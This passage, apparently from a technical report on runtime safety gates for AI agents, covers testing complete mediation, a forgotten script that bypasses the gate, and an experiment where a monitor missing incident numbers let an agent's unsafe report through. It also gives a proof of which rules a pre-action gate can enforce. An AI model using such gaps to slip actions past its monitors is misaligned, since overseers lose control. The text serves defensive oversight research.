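Stale-state and conflict faults test whether the gate judges actions against the actual state. Verifier faults test whether the gate rejects unsafe actions and still blocks them when the verifier breaks down. None of the three classes tests whether every action passes through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation, yet the other properties depend on it. The guarantee Liu and colleagues give for their wireless controller also applies only under stated assumptions about enforcement.

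Complete mediation needs its own tests. The tester can send a shutdown command directly to the power switch and confirm that the switch rejects it. In operation, the team can compare the switch's log with the gate's log, since any shutdown without a matching approval bypassed the gate. Ideally, only the gate holds the credentials for the switch, so a forgotten script that calls the switch directly fails instead of working unnoticed.

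The gate also has to receive the information its rule depends on. In another of Ferrando's experiments, an agent needed approval for each incident before sending a report about it. One monitor checked the approvals, and another checked the text and destination of each report. When the approval monitor received both the approvals and the incident numbers, the two monitors together blocked all six unsafe reports and neither of the two safe ones. Without the incident numbers, the approval monitor let an approval for one incident count for another, and an unsafe report went out. Without the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

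Even a gate with perfect information cannot enforce every rule. Ray proves that a gate which must decide before an irreversible action, and must never interfere with acceptable behaviour, can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment. "Never cut the power to a server with a job" is such a rule, but "Every server that goes off eventually comes back on" is not, because a server that is off could still come back on later. When the gate decides on a shutdown, it cannot predict whether the policy will ever propose switching the server back on, and it cannot make the policy do so. That rule needs another mechanism, such as a timer that restarts the server, which needs its own fault tests.
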